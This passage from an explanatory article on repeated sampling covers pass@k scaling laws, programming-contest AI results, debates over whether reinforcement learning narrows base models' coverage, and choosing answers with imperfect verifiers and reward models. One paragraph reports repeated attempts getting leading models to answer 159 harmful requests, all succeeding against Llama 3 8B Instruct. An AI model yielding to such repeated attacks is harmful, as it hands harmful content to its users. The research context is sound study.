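| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 58% | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | about 0 | 0.004% | 37% | 88% | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.005% | about 100% | 0.00005 |

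A task's chance of failure falls close to zero once the number of tries is well past 1/p, where p is the chance of solving it in one try, so harder tasks need more tries. With one task of each kind, coverage rises by about 30 points for each tenfold increase in tries between 10 and 1,000, which is the log-linear pattern. In the larger benchmark, each tenfold increase cuts the number of unsolved tasks to roughly a tenth, which is a power law with b = 1. By 100 tries the easy tasks are solved and most of the failures are medium tasks, and by 1,000 the single hard task accounts for nearly all of them. The benchmark has no harder tasks, so beyond that point the power law breaks down and failure falls exponentially.

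The general calculation is short. Suppose that for small p, the density of tasks with success rate p is C·p^(b−1), where C is a constant. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk), so for large k the share of tasks still unsolved is about

∫ C·p^(b−1)·e^(−pk) dp = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

with the integral running from zero upwards. Substituting u = pk brings the factor k^(−b) outside the integral. What remains inside is the gamma function Γ(b), which does not depend on k. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: a benchmark can follow this power law only if it has such a tail of tasks with tiny success rates.

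They checked the explanation against the Pythia models' attempts at 128 mathematics problems and against repeated attempts to make leading AI systems answer 159 harmful requests. On each problem or request, the failure rate fell exponentially with more attempts. The average across problems or requests followed a power law for most models, but for Llama 3 8B Instruct it fell faster than any power law. The attacks on that model had succeeded on every request within the number of tries allowed, so there was no tail of very hard cases.

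A smooth benchmark curve mostly describes how difficulty is spread across the tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues used this to forecast the power law's exponent by first estimating the spread of success rates. On simulated data, this took 100 to 10,000 times less computation than fitting the curve directly. The forecast still depends on an assumed shape for the hardest tasks, because a model that fails a task 10,000 times in a row could have a success rate of one in a million or zero.

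### Models that test their own programs

These sampling results are now out of date. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares an AlphaCode-style system with a later model that had learned to do some of the same work itself. The main test was the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students with six problems worth 100 points each. It gives partial credit for subtasks and allows up to 50 submissions per problem.

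OpenAI entered the contest with o1-ioi, a version of its reasoning model o1 with extra training on programming. The engineers split the problems into subtasks, sampled 10,000 programs for each subtask, clustered them by behaviour and ranked them with a formula tuned on earlier years' problems. The system scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 randomly chosen programs per problem would have earned 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the system would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

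Afterwards OpenAI ran its next model, o3, on the same problems, which dated from after the model's training data. It sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. o3 scored 395.64 without the hand-built strategy, but still with a thousand samples per problem. It also did part of the old strategy's work within each attempt. When solutions to a problem were hard to check, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared its outputs with those of the fast one. OpenAI had not designed this step, which emerged from reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever led to success.

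In 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) within the students' five-hour limit, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. GPT-5 solved 11 of them, and an experimental model needed nine submissions to solve the last, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

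The AtCoder World Tour Finals have one division for exact algorithms and another for open-ended optimisation. In 2025 OpenAI's model came second in optimisation, but its models weren't good enough to enter the algorithm division. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI won both divisions in 2026. Its system solved all five algorithm problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. An OpenAI researcher told viewers that the system was a model with a small harness (the surrounding software) for using more computation during the contest. It solved three of the problems quickly, but the fourth took about three hours and several failed attempts, and the fifth took even longer.

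Heavy sampling is still used. At the IOI in August 2026, an NVIDIA system scored 535.4 out of 600 under the human contestants' time and submission limits. The best human, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27 (Global Times, *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics*, 2026). According to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026), the system generated 200 programs per problem in each of four rounds and 1,000 in a fifth. After each round it submitted ten and used the judge's scores to guide the next round. It used up to 760 GPUs at once, and Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a comparison at equal resources.

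They stored the model's numbers at lower precision, which cut its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% but let it write 3.7 times as fast. They judged that more attempts of lower quality would win more points in the time available.

### Whether costly sampling foretold cheap competence

In programming contests, models first showed competence through massive sampling and later needed far less of it. Ultra-CC, the largest general model from Ficek and colleagues, solves an average of 57.4% of the ICPC 2025 problems with one attempt each, and they had removed those problems from the data they used to train it further. That is well above AlphaCode's solve rate with a million programs, and the problems are surely harder.

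Each attempt is now much longer, though. On IOI problems, Ultra-CC writes about 90,000 tokens per attempt, while AlphaCode's programs could have at most 768. But a million AlphaCode programs averaging only 200 tokens would still total 200 million tokens, over 2,000 times as many as one Ultra-CC attempt. The two models use similar numbers of parameters for each token (55 billion and 41 billion), so the saving in tokens is also a saving in computation.

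Rare successes might also plausibly help a model learn to succeed with fewer samples. In the type of reinforcement learning that Ficek and colleagues used, the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and learns only if some succeed and some fail, so it learns nothing from a task it never solves. If its success rate is one in a thousand, only about 1.6% of these groups of attempts include a success, but training can start from those. Automatic tests matter here too, because training uses their results.

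However, nearly all of the improvement that Ficek and colleagues measured came from training their smaller model to imitate solutions written by a stronger one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The smaller model initially scored 130 points on IOI 2025 with one sample, and 272 when they kept its best result on each subtask from 200 samples. After training, it scored 291 with one sample. Without knowing about the imitation step, the 272 could be mistaken for a successful forecast of the 291. Reinforcement learning without that step raised the model's score only from 21.7% to 24.9% of the available points, although that run was short.

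The tasks that sampling did not solve are a bigger problem for the forecast. With a million programs per problem, AlphaCode still failed on about two thirds of its validation set. Within four years, AI systems were winning contests with much harder problems. If the problems AlphaCode never solved became easy soon after the ones it solved through massive sampling, then its successes were weak evidence of which tasks would come to need little compute, and at most showed which would do so first.

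The successive contest results also have too much in common to count as separate confirmations. They come from one field with automatic grading, a huge archive of human solutions and several rich companies competing for the same prizes, and each system borrowed from earlier ones. Chess followed a similar path from heavy search to a strong trained network, but it too has clear rules and an unlimited supply of practice games. These cases make it reasonable to expect costs to fall quickly where a computer can check the answers. They give much less reason to expect the same in legal advice or business planning.

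A better test would track individual problems. It would compare those AlphaCode solved only with its largest sampling budgets with those it never solved, and check which group later models solved more easily. The comparison between AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2 can't settle this because it shows only that they solved the same total share of problems. The problems AlphaCode 2 solved with 100 samples may not be the ones AlphaCode needed a million samples to solve.

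## Base models that overtake trained models after hundreds of tries

Researchers can get close to such a test by training a model further and giving the original and trained versions the same problems. Several groups have done this and often found that the original solves more of the problems if it gets enough tries.

The original version is usually a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Developers often train it further by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks each final answer against the known one, or runs tests if the solution is code, without checking the reasoning. Training makes the solutions that passed more likely and the others less likely. In GRPO, a popular version of this method, each solution's weight in the update is its reward (1 or 0) minus the group's average, divided by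 the group's standard deviation. If one solution in eight is correct, it gets a weight of about +2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4.

### The crossover

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning. The team used six sets of mathematics problems, ranging from school word problems (GSM8K) to the 30 problems of a hard American competition (AIME24). They also tested programming and problems with pictures, usually starting from models that had already learned to follow instructions. They drew 128 samples per problem for most of the mathematics sets and 1,024 for AIME24.

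The trained models were well ahead on a single try, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B over one training run, tested on 821 competition problems it had not trained on.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

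Yue and colleagues concluded that training concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already produce, and loses some others. On AIME24, the trained 7B model solved 19 problems, while the base model solved those 19 and four more. On part of a programming benchmark, the trained model solved 20 problems and its starting model solved 23, with 19 in common. The trained model's solutions were also among those the base model was most likely to write, though this check covered only two problems. By contrast, a 7B model trained to imitate solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead of its base model at every k.

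The base model doesn't win in all of their results, though. They compared six reinforcement learning algorithms on the same 821 problems, and three matched or slightly beat the base model at k = 256. On MATH500, an easier set, all six were slightly ahead. The more robust finding is that the trained models' large lead on the first try mostly disappears after a few hundred tries.

In the same comparison, the base model's pass@256 was 69%, but none of the six training algorithms got above about 28% on the first try. This suggests that a high pass@256 is not a latent competence, since training should then have turned much of that 69% into success on the first try.

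### Right answers without right reasoning

With hundreds of tries, a model can also reach a correct answer without solving the problem. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would find the answer to about 64% of the problems, or 19 of the 30. Language models don't guess evenly across the range, so this doesn't show that they were guessing, but it does make a score of 23 out of 30 less impressive.

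Yue and colleagues knew about this problem and checked some solutions by hand. They first removed the AIME24 problems that the base model could occasionally answer without writing out its reasoning, which left 18. The base model solved seven of these in fewer than 5% of its tries. One of the seven was ambiguous, and five of the other six had at least one correct derivation. On GSM8K, 24 of 25 problems had one. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible.

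Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024), in *Keep Guessing?*, measured how far guessing alone can go. Their baseline never reads the question. It lists the answers in the benchmark's training set from most to least common and submits the top k to every problem. They ran it on the 128 competition problems from *Large Language Monkeys*, using the samples that Brown and colleagues had already drawn. These are the results at k = 1,000, with Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the model:

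| How the 1,000 answers were produced | Problems with a correct answer among them |
|---|---|
| 1,000 samples from the model | 97% |
| 10 samples from the model, then the 990 commonest answers | 91% |
| The 1,000 commonest answers | 73% |

The list missed 27 points' worth of problems, and the model found the answer to 24 points' worth of them, so it was doing more than guessing. But ten samples and a list came close to the same result, and Yona and colleagues suggest that a model either knows the answer or can't do much better than an informed guess. The list does have one advantage, because all of its answers are different, whereas a model often repeats itself.

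Every Pythia model did worse than the list, including the smallest ones, whose coverage had climbed steeply in the earlier study. Yona and colleagues looked at ten correct answers from the 12-billion-parameter version and found wrong reasoning behind nine. On a problem about two cyclists, the model multiplied a ratio of two by an unexplained five, wrote 10 = 4x, concluded x = 5, and was marked correct. On a set of factual questions about people, places and things, the list even beat the stronger Gemma 2 and Gemini models at large k.

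If a blind list covers 73% of the problems, a model could reach the same coverage without skill. The model may still have solved some of those problems properly, since a correct solution can also end in a common answer like 2. The baseline works only where answers are short and repeat across problems, so it can't be used on programs or proofs.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the crossover in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counting a sample as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. They called the resulting score CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning. Another model, with 8 billion parameters, judged the reasoning in each solution several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up as usual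 when only answers were graded, but the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024 once reasoning was graded too. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended.

The effect was less clear on two easier sets, where the base model solved most problems properly within a few tries. On Minerva, which has many physics problems, the trained model showed no improvement.

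Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for answers could improve reasoning. Suppose that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability α and faulty reasoning with a lower probability β, and that a share c of the solutions reason correctly. In a large group, the average GRPO weights are then

(1 − c)(α − β)/σ for correct reasoning and −c(α − β)/σ for faulty reasoning,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With c = 0.1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, these come to about +1.9 and −0.2, so training favours correct reasoning even though nobody checks it. The argument fails on problems where a bad shortcut gives the right answer just as often. In their own training run, the model was soon giving correct answers to nearly all the easy training questions, while a substantial share of its solutions still had flawed reasoning.

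The two checks on reasoning are hard to reconcile. Yue and colleagues used human readers, but only on a few dozen problems, and required only one sound derivation per problem. Wen and colleagues checked everything, but with a small model that they admit makes mistakes. If that model tended to mark terse solutions as incomplete, it could have produced part of the gap they report. Lucky answers probably explain some of the base models' advantage on competition mathematics, but they can't explain why base models also overtake trained models in programming.

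### Longer training and newer results

Another reply is that the early experiments stopped too soon. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 project, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and reported that the model's coverage grew. Its developers suspected that earlier work had stuck to one subject, usually mathematics, and ended before the models had explored much. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes ProRL's expansion as largest where the starting model was weak.

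Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, retested ProRL's model along with many others. Yang first checked whether the published crossovers were more than noise, since neighbouring points on a pass@k curve reuse the same samples and two curves can cross by chance. To count a crossover as real, Yang required statistical evidence that the trained model led its base model at some small k and trailed it at some larger k. Nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on, were tested with the usual limits on answer length. Only one passed, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for running many tests. This is weak evidence against a crossover because 1,000 problems are often too few to detect a small one.

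The limit on answer length affected whether the curves crossed. A model that hits the limit before giving an answer fails the problem, and base models tend to give long, rambling answers. With 8,000 tokens per answer, the limit cut off 31% of one base model's answers and 12% of the trained version's, and the curves did not cross. With 32,000 tokens, the base model could usually finish, and there was a statistically solid crossover.

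Yang then assembled 1,060 competition problems that were absent from the other test sets and from the training data of one of the models, and drew 128 samples per problem from each model with the 32,000-token limit. ProRL's model led its starting model by 11 points on one try and trailed it by two points at 128. The other small model led and trailed its starting model by similar amounts. Two 7B models showed no clear loss. The table compares these results with one from *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics and also tested it on other tasks. BoxNet is a puzzle that the base model solved on only 3.8% of single tries.

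| Trained model | Test | Change at k = 1 | Largest k | Change at that k | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 450 steps | Competition mathematics | +18.1 | 256 | −5.2 | Yue and colleagues |
| ProRL-1.5B | New competition problems | +11.4 | 128 | −2.1 | Yang |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | New competition problems | +7.6 | 128 | −2.0 | Yang |
| AceReason-7B | New competition problems | +5.3 | 128 | +0.8 | Yang |
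| Skywork-OR1-7B | New competition problems | +3.7 | 128 | −0.1 | Yang |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on mathematics | BoxNet | +6.1 | 1,024 | +17.0 | Cheng and colleagues |

(Changes are in percentage points, compared with the model before reinforcement learning.)

On mathematics, Cheng and colleagues mostly saw the usual pattern, in which training raises pass@1 and lowers pass@1,024. The BoxNet result fits ProRL's claim about weak starting points. It also makes sense arithmetically, since the score of a model that already solves nearly everything in 1,000 tries can fall much further than it can rise.

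Three other papers from 2026 also found gains on tasks that are hard to solve by luck. *AuXSpec* describes a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications of what a program should do. Within 256 tries, it solved 85.7% of the test problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3% afterwards. The later version solved 33 problems that the earlier one never did, and lost one. However, the earlier version was not a base model, as it had already trained on examples. In a controlled experiment, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* reports that a base model rarely solved the hardest problems even in 1,024 tries, but could solve them within 16 after reinforcement learning. *KARL* reports a similar gain for agents that search for information, with two tries by the trained agent beating 16 by the original. But 16 tries may be too few to show a crossover, since most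 of those in mathematics came later.

Long training can also reduce the number of problems a model solves when given many tries. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) followed one model on 150 problems with 320 samples each. The model solved 91 of the problems after 50 training steps, but after 275 steps it solved only 58 of those 91 and no new ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) found that going from 5 to 20 passes through the training data raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. The paper points out that once a model solves a problem in one try out of eight, its pass@256 on that problem is practically 100%. Further practice can't raise that figure, but it keeps narrowing the range of solutions the model tries. Training only on problems with no success in eight tries raised pass@256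 on difficult benchmarks above the base model's.

A fall in the number of problems solved can therefore hide real gains. In the ordinary training runs that Chen, Zheng and colleagues followed, models learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number. In an example from Yang, ProRL's starting model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 tries. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Across the models that showed a crossover, hard problems became easier on average, and the whole loss came from 2–3% of problems on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer.

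The claim that reinforcement learning never adds anything is too strong, at least for any number of tries that someone could pay for. But Yue and colleagues were right that when a model trains on mathematics it can already half do, training can often make common the solutions that the base model already finds occasionally. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong by default and right after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 tries, but its average success rate on a single sample was already 23.5%, so those problems were never far out of reach.

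### Counting the tasks a model solves reliably

Pass@k at large k blurs the difference between rare and reliable success. To separate them, *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi et al., 2025) proposes Cover@τ, the share of tasks that a model solves with probability at least τ. Cover@0.8, for example, counts only the tasks that the model gets right at least 80% of the time.

Write G(τ) for Cover@τ. Dragoi and colleagues prove that

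pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · G(τ) dτ

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Pass@k is thus a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ. At k = 1 every τ has the same weight. As k grows, the weight moves towards zero, and at k = 256 about 95% of it lies below τ = 0.012. A pass@256 score therefore describes almost entirely how many tasks the model solves at least about once in 100 tries, and says very little about how many it solves reliably.

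As k grows without limit, all the weight concentrates near τ = 0, so pass@k approaches the share of tasks on which the model has any chance of success. Brown and colleagues noted that this share is 100% for a model that gives every possible text a nonzero probability.

Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several algorithms and tested it on five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems. The starting model solved 14.9% of the problems in at least one of every five attempts, but only 1.1% in at least four of every five. After ordinary GRPO training, the figures were 22.7% and 12.0%. On the probability problems, the starting model clearly did best when one success in a large number of attempts (large k) counted as solving a problem. Its lead came from problems it almost never solved, and its score fell sharply when the required success rate (τ)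 was raised to 0.025, or one success in 40 attempts.

Cover@τ has practical limits too. Somebody has to choose τ, and telling a success rate of 0.1% from zero still takes thousands of samples.

Suppose model A solves half the tasks in a benchmark 90% of the time and never solves the rest, while model B solves each task 2% of the time.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 45% | 2% |
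| pass@35 | 50% | 51% |
| pass@256 | 50% | 99% |
| Cover@0.01 | 50% | 100% |
| Cover@0.5 | 50% | 0% |

Model B overtakes model A at the 35th try. Which model is more competent depends first on where B's 2% success rate per try comes from. If the benchmark has 50 possible answers, all equally common, a program that guesses at random also solves each task 2% of the time and scores 99% at k = 256. B's score is evidence of some ability only if the answers are hard to guess.

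Even then, A is the better model for anyone who asks a question once and has to act on the reply. Someone who asks B for medical advice will get bad advice 49 times in 50 and won't know which answer is the good one. A is also fairly easy to use safely once people have learned which half of the tasks it can do.

B is more useful to someone who can check answers quickly and reliably and needs only one success per task, such as someone searching for a proof that a computer can verify. B may also be the better model to train further. On every task, about 28% of B's groups of 16 attempts would include at least one success, and GRPO could learn from those groups. A's attempts would give GRPO nothing to learn from on the half of the tasks that A never solves.

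With a good check, the best plan is to try A first and switch to B if A fails twice, because there is then a 99% chance that A can't do the task. This plan solves nearly every task within 256 tries and takes about half as many tries on average as using B alone.

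## Picking the best of many answers without an answer key

A model that solves each task once in 50 tries is useful only to someone who can tell which try succeeded. Without software tests or an answer key, a system that draws many samples needs another way to choose which one to submit.

### Four ways to choose

The simplest rule is a majority vote, which submits the most common final answer among the samples. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 30% of its samples but gives one particular wrong answer in 40%. Adding samples then makes the vote more likely to be wrong. If the wrong answers are instead scattered, with none above 10%, a vote among a hundred samples is almost always right. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that a vote depends on whether the model's most common answer is correct, unlike coverage, which depends on what the model could ever produce.

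A second model can score the samples in place of an answer key. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) drew 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 school word problems and marked each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer. They then trained a model to predict the mark. Picking the top-scoring solution out of 100 improved accuracy about as much as making the original model 30 times larger.

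Grading only the final answer doesn't show where a solution went wrong, and it rewards bad reasoning that happens to end in the right number. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people label about 800,000 individual steps, mostly in wrong solutions that looked convincing. Their scoring model estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. Choosing from 1,860 samples per problem, it picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. Its lead over majority voting and over a scorer trained on final answers widened as the number of samples grew. On newer exam questions, with 100 samples each, it got 72.9%, against 63.8% for the final-answer scorer and 61.3% for voting. The two scorers were trained on different data, but scoring steps also did better in a smaller controlled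 experiment.

Finally, a model can judge its own samples. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of doing this. The model can score each answer alone or see several side by side, and it can repeat the evaluation and average the scores.

### Correct answers that selection misses

Brown and colleagues compared coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, with the accuracy of the answers that selection methods picked. On 128 competition mathematics problems, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 82.9% to 98.4%. They selected answers by voting, with a scoring model, and by a vote weighted by the scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. In most of their experiments, accuracy had leveled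 off by about 100 samples.

Part of that 57-point gap probably comes from lucky guesses. Yona and colleagues found that guessing can produce many right answers on these problems, but no judge of reasoning should accept such solutions. The samples also contained good solutions, though. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that reached the right answer to school word problems, and the reasoning was sound in over 90% of them. On the problems that the model got right at most a tenth of the time, 11 of the 15 solutions were sound. Three of the other four were for a problem whose official answer was wrong.

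### The limit set by an imperfect verifier

Suppose a verifier accepts or rejects each sample, and the system submits one of the accepted samples at random. Let p be the chance that a sample is correct, t the chance that the verifier accepts a correct sample, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A sample is then both correct and accepted with probability pt, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is therefore

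pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The number of samples doesn't appear in this expression. Drawing more samples makes the verifier more likely to accept at least one answer, but the share of accepted answers that are correct stays the same.

If a verifier accepts every correct answer and only 2% of wrong ones, and the model succeeds once in 100 tries, an accepted answer is correct about 34% of the time. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 tries, that falls to about 5%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the exact probability of submitting a correct answer after N samples. It is the expression above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that the verifier accepts any one sample. The table applies this formula to both models.

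| Samples | Coverage, p = 0.01 | Correct answer submitted, p = 0.01 | Coverage, p = 0.001 | Correct answer submitted, p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 32% | 9.5% | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | about 100% | 34% | 63% | 4.8% |

The verifier is nearly as good as a perfect one with ten samples, but with a thousand it usually fails to pick a correct answer even when the samples include one. For an accepted answer from the one-in-a-thousand model to be right 90% of the time, the verifier could accept only about one in 9,000 wrong answers. A proof checker can meet that standard, but few other verifiers can.

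Checking each answer twice helps less when both checks tend to make the same mistakes, as real checks do. If their mistakes were independent, only 0.04% of wrong answers would pass both, and the 34% and 5% would rise to 96% and 71%. Iyengar examined eight language models' verdicts on answers that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had given to 500 competition mathematics problems. A single judge accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges accepted 96% of the correct answers and 53% of the wrong ones, so the final score barely changed.

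On the science questions in GPQA, the same procedure did help. Nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and with 64 samples per question, the rate at which the system submitted a correct answer rose by 4.8 percentage points. Whether a second opinion is worthwhile therefore depends on whether the judges tend to make the same mistakes on that kind of question, and checking this requires some labelled examples.

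Rejecting correct answers matters mainly when there are few samples. Iyengar found that filtering a software-repair agent's single attempt through a judge cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some good repairs and the agent had no other attempt to use.

### Programs that pass incomplete tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested this limit on code. HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming problems, each have an extended version with many more tests. The study used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to determine which programs were actually correct. It sampled at least 200 programs per problem on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

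Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to fail the extended ones. For several models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o. More samples could not have closed that gap, because the additional programs that passed would have been correct at the same rate.

Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B show that an accepted program is more likely to be wrong with each retry. They count 58% of the HumanEval problems as easy for this model, which solves them in 87% of attempts. It solves the rest in 13% of attempts. The original tests accept every correct program and about a quarter of the wrong ones. By the formula above, a program that passes is correct 96% of the time on an easy problem and 37% of the time on a hard one. The chance that the problem is hard rises from 42% to 83% after one rejection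 and to 97% after two. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, a third attempt does more harm than good on average, even ignoring the computation it uses.

The same pattern appeared in the real samples. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown. For some other models, errors built up more slowly and more attempts were worthwhile. Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests, and these were small exercises with tests written by people. Tests written by a model might be worse, and might also reject correct programs.

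Iyengar reports that on HumanEval, 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, pass the original tests, compared with 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes are subtler, so simple tests miss a larger share of them. But a strong model also makes far fewer mistakes, so its programs that pass can still be more likely to be correct. If Vicuna-7B were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 85%, then 88% of Vicuna-7B's accepted programs would be correct, compared with 95% of GPT-4o's.

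### Choosing too hard

Scoring models rank answers instead of accepting or rejecting them, so the system can keep looking for a higher score. As the number of samples grows, accuracy comes to depend on how often the highest-scoring answers are right. Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy rise up to about 400 samples per problem and then fall. They suggest that a longer search eventually finds wrong solutions that the scoring model rates very highly, a problem researchers call over-optimisation.

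Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied picking the best of many answers to general requests. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a large scoring model instead and treated its scores as the true quality. They trained smaller scoring models to imitate it, used these to pick the best of n answers, and checked how the large model scored the answers picked.

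To measure how hard they were selecting, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the answers that best-of-n submits with the answers the model gives on a single try. Suppose no two answers have the same score, and let u be the share of the model's answers that score below a given one. Best-of-n submits that answer n·u^(n−1) times as often as a single try would. Averaging the natural logarithm of this ratio over the submitted answers gives

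log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 3.6 for 100 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000, so the distance grows very slowly with n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that the formula is only an upper bound on the true distance. If a model has just two possible answers, each equally likely, best-of-n submits the better one nearly every time as n grows. The true distance can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, but the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice among its n samples, as with long free-form text.

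With d as the square root of the distance, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in true quality followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the scoring model. Quality rises until d reaches α/2β and then falls. They settled on this form using up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results at up to 60,000. Larger scoring models and more training data gave better true quality.

With best-of-n, quality declines slowly after its peak. If it peaks at 1,000 samples, the formula implies that choosing from 60,000 would lose only about 9% of the gain, and that losing all of it would take around 50 billion. So drawing too many samples usually just wastes money, though *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) derives a worse case, in which the loss grows at least in proportion to the square root of n.

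Random errors in the scores can't explain the fall in quality by themselves. If the score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing a higher-scoring answer still raises true quality on average, but by less. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulated a verifier whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with the truth. Choosing the highest-scoring of 4,096 answers still gave half the gain of a perfect verifier. For quality to go down, some bad answers must have features that the scoring model systematically overrates.

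More training data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that performance grows roughly as the square root of either the KL distance or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used in training, whichever is smaller. Once the data is the limit, benefiting from twice the KL distance requires squaring the number of comparisons.

### How much of the gap newer methods close

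Verifiers have improved considerably since Brown and colleagues' tests. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined many scoring models and judges, none larger than 72 billion parameters, into a system called Weaver. It estimates how far to trust each verifier mostly from how often the verifiers agree with one another, using correct labels for only about 1% of the questions. The answers Weaver chose from Llama 3.3 70B averaged 87.7% accuracy across several reasoning and mathematics tests, compared with 86.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained specially for reasoning. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a small model to imitate the combined scores, which kept nearly all of the accuracy and cut the computation needed for checking by up to 99.97%.

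Even so, they report that Weaver shrank the gap between coverage and selected accuracy by only 14.5% on average. The method also assumes that the verifiers err independently, given whether an answer is correct. Iyengar found overlapping mistakes in Weaver's own published data, which suggests that the assumption often fails. Using the combined scores from the same data, Iyengar got 86–93% on the mathematics problems but only about 43% on GPQA, where a single judge's verdict got 46–49%.

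On narrower tasks, a trained verifier can close most of the gap. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports one for Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. On puzzles where the samples included both right and wrong answers, majority voting picked a wrong answer 24.7% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the verifier. Almost all of the improvement came on puzzles where correct answers were in the minority.

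Models have also become better at judging their own answers. Buvanesh and colleagues had two models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, each choose among 128 of their own answers to mathematics, programming and puzzle problems. Their method, SCORPIO, randomly splits the answers into groups of four, has the model score the answers in each group together, then repeats this with new groups. It beat the best earlier method by up to seven points, often with less compute. But it still fell an average of 14.3 points short of coverage, and further judging did not close the gap.

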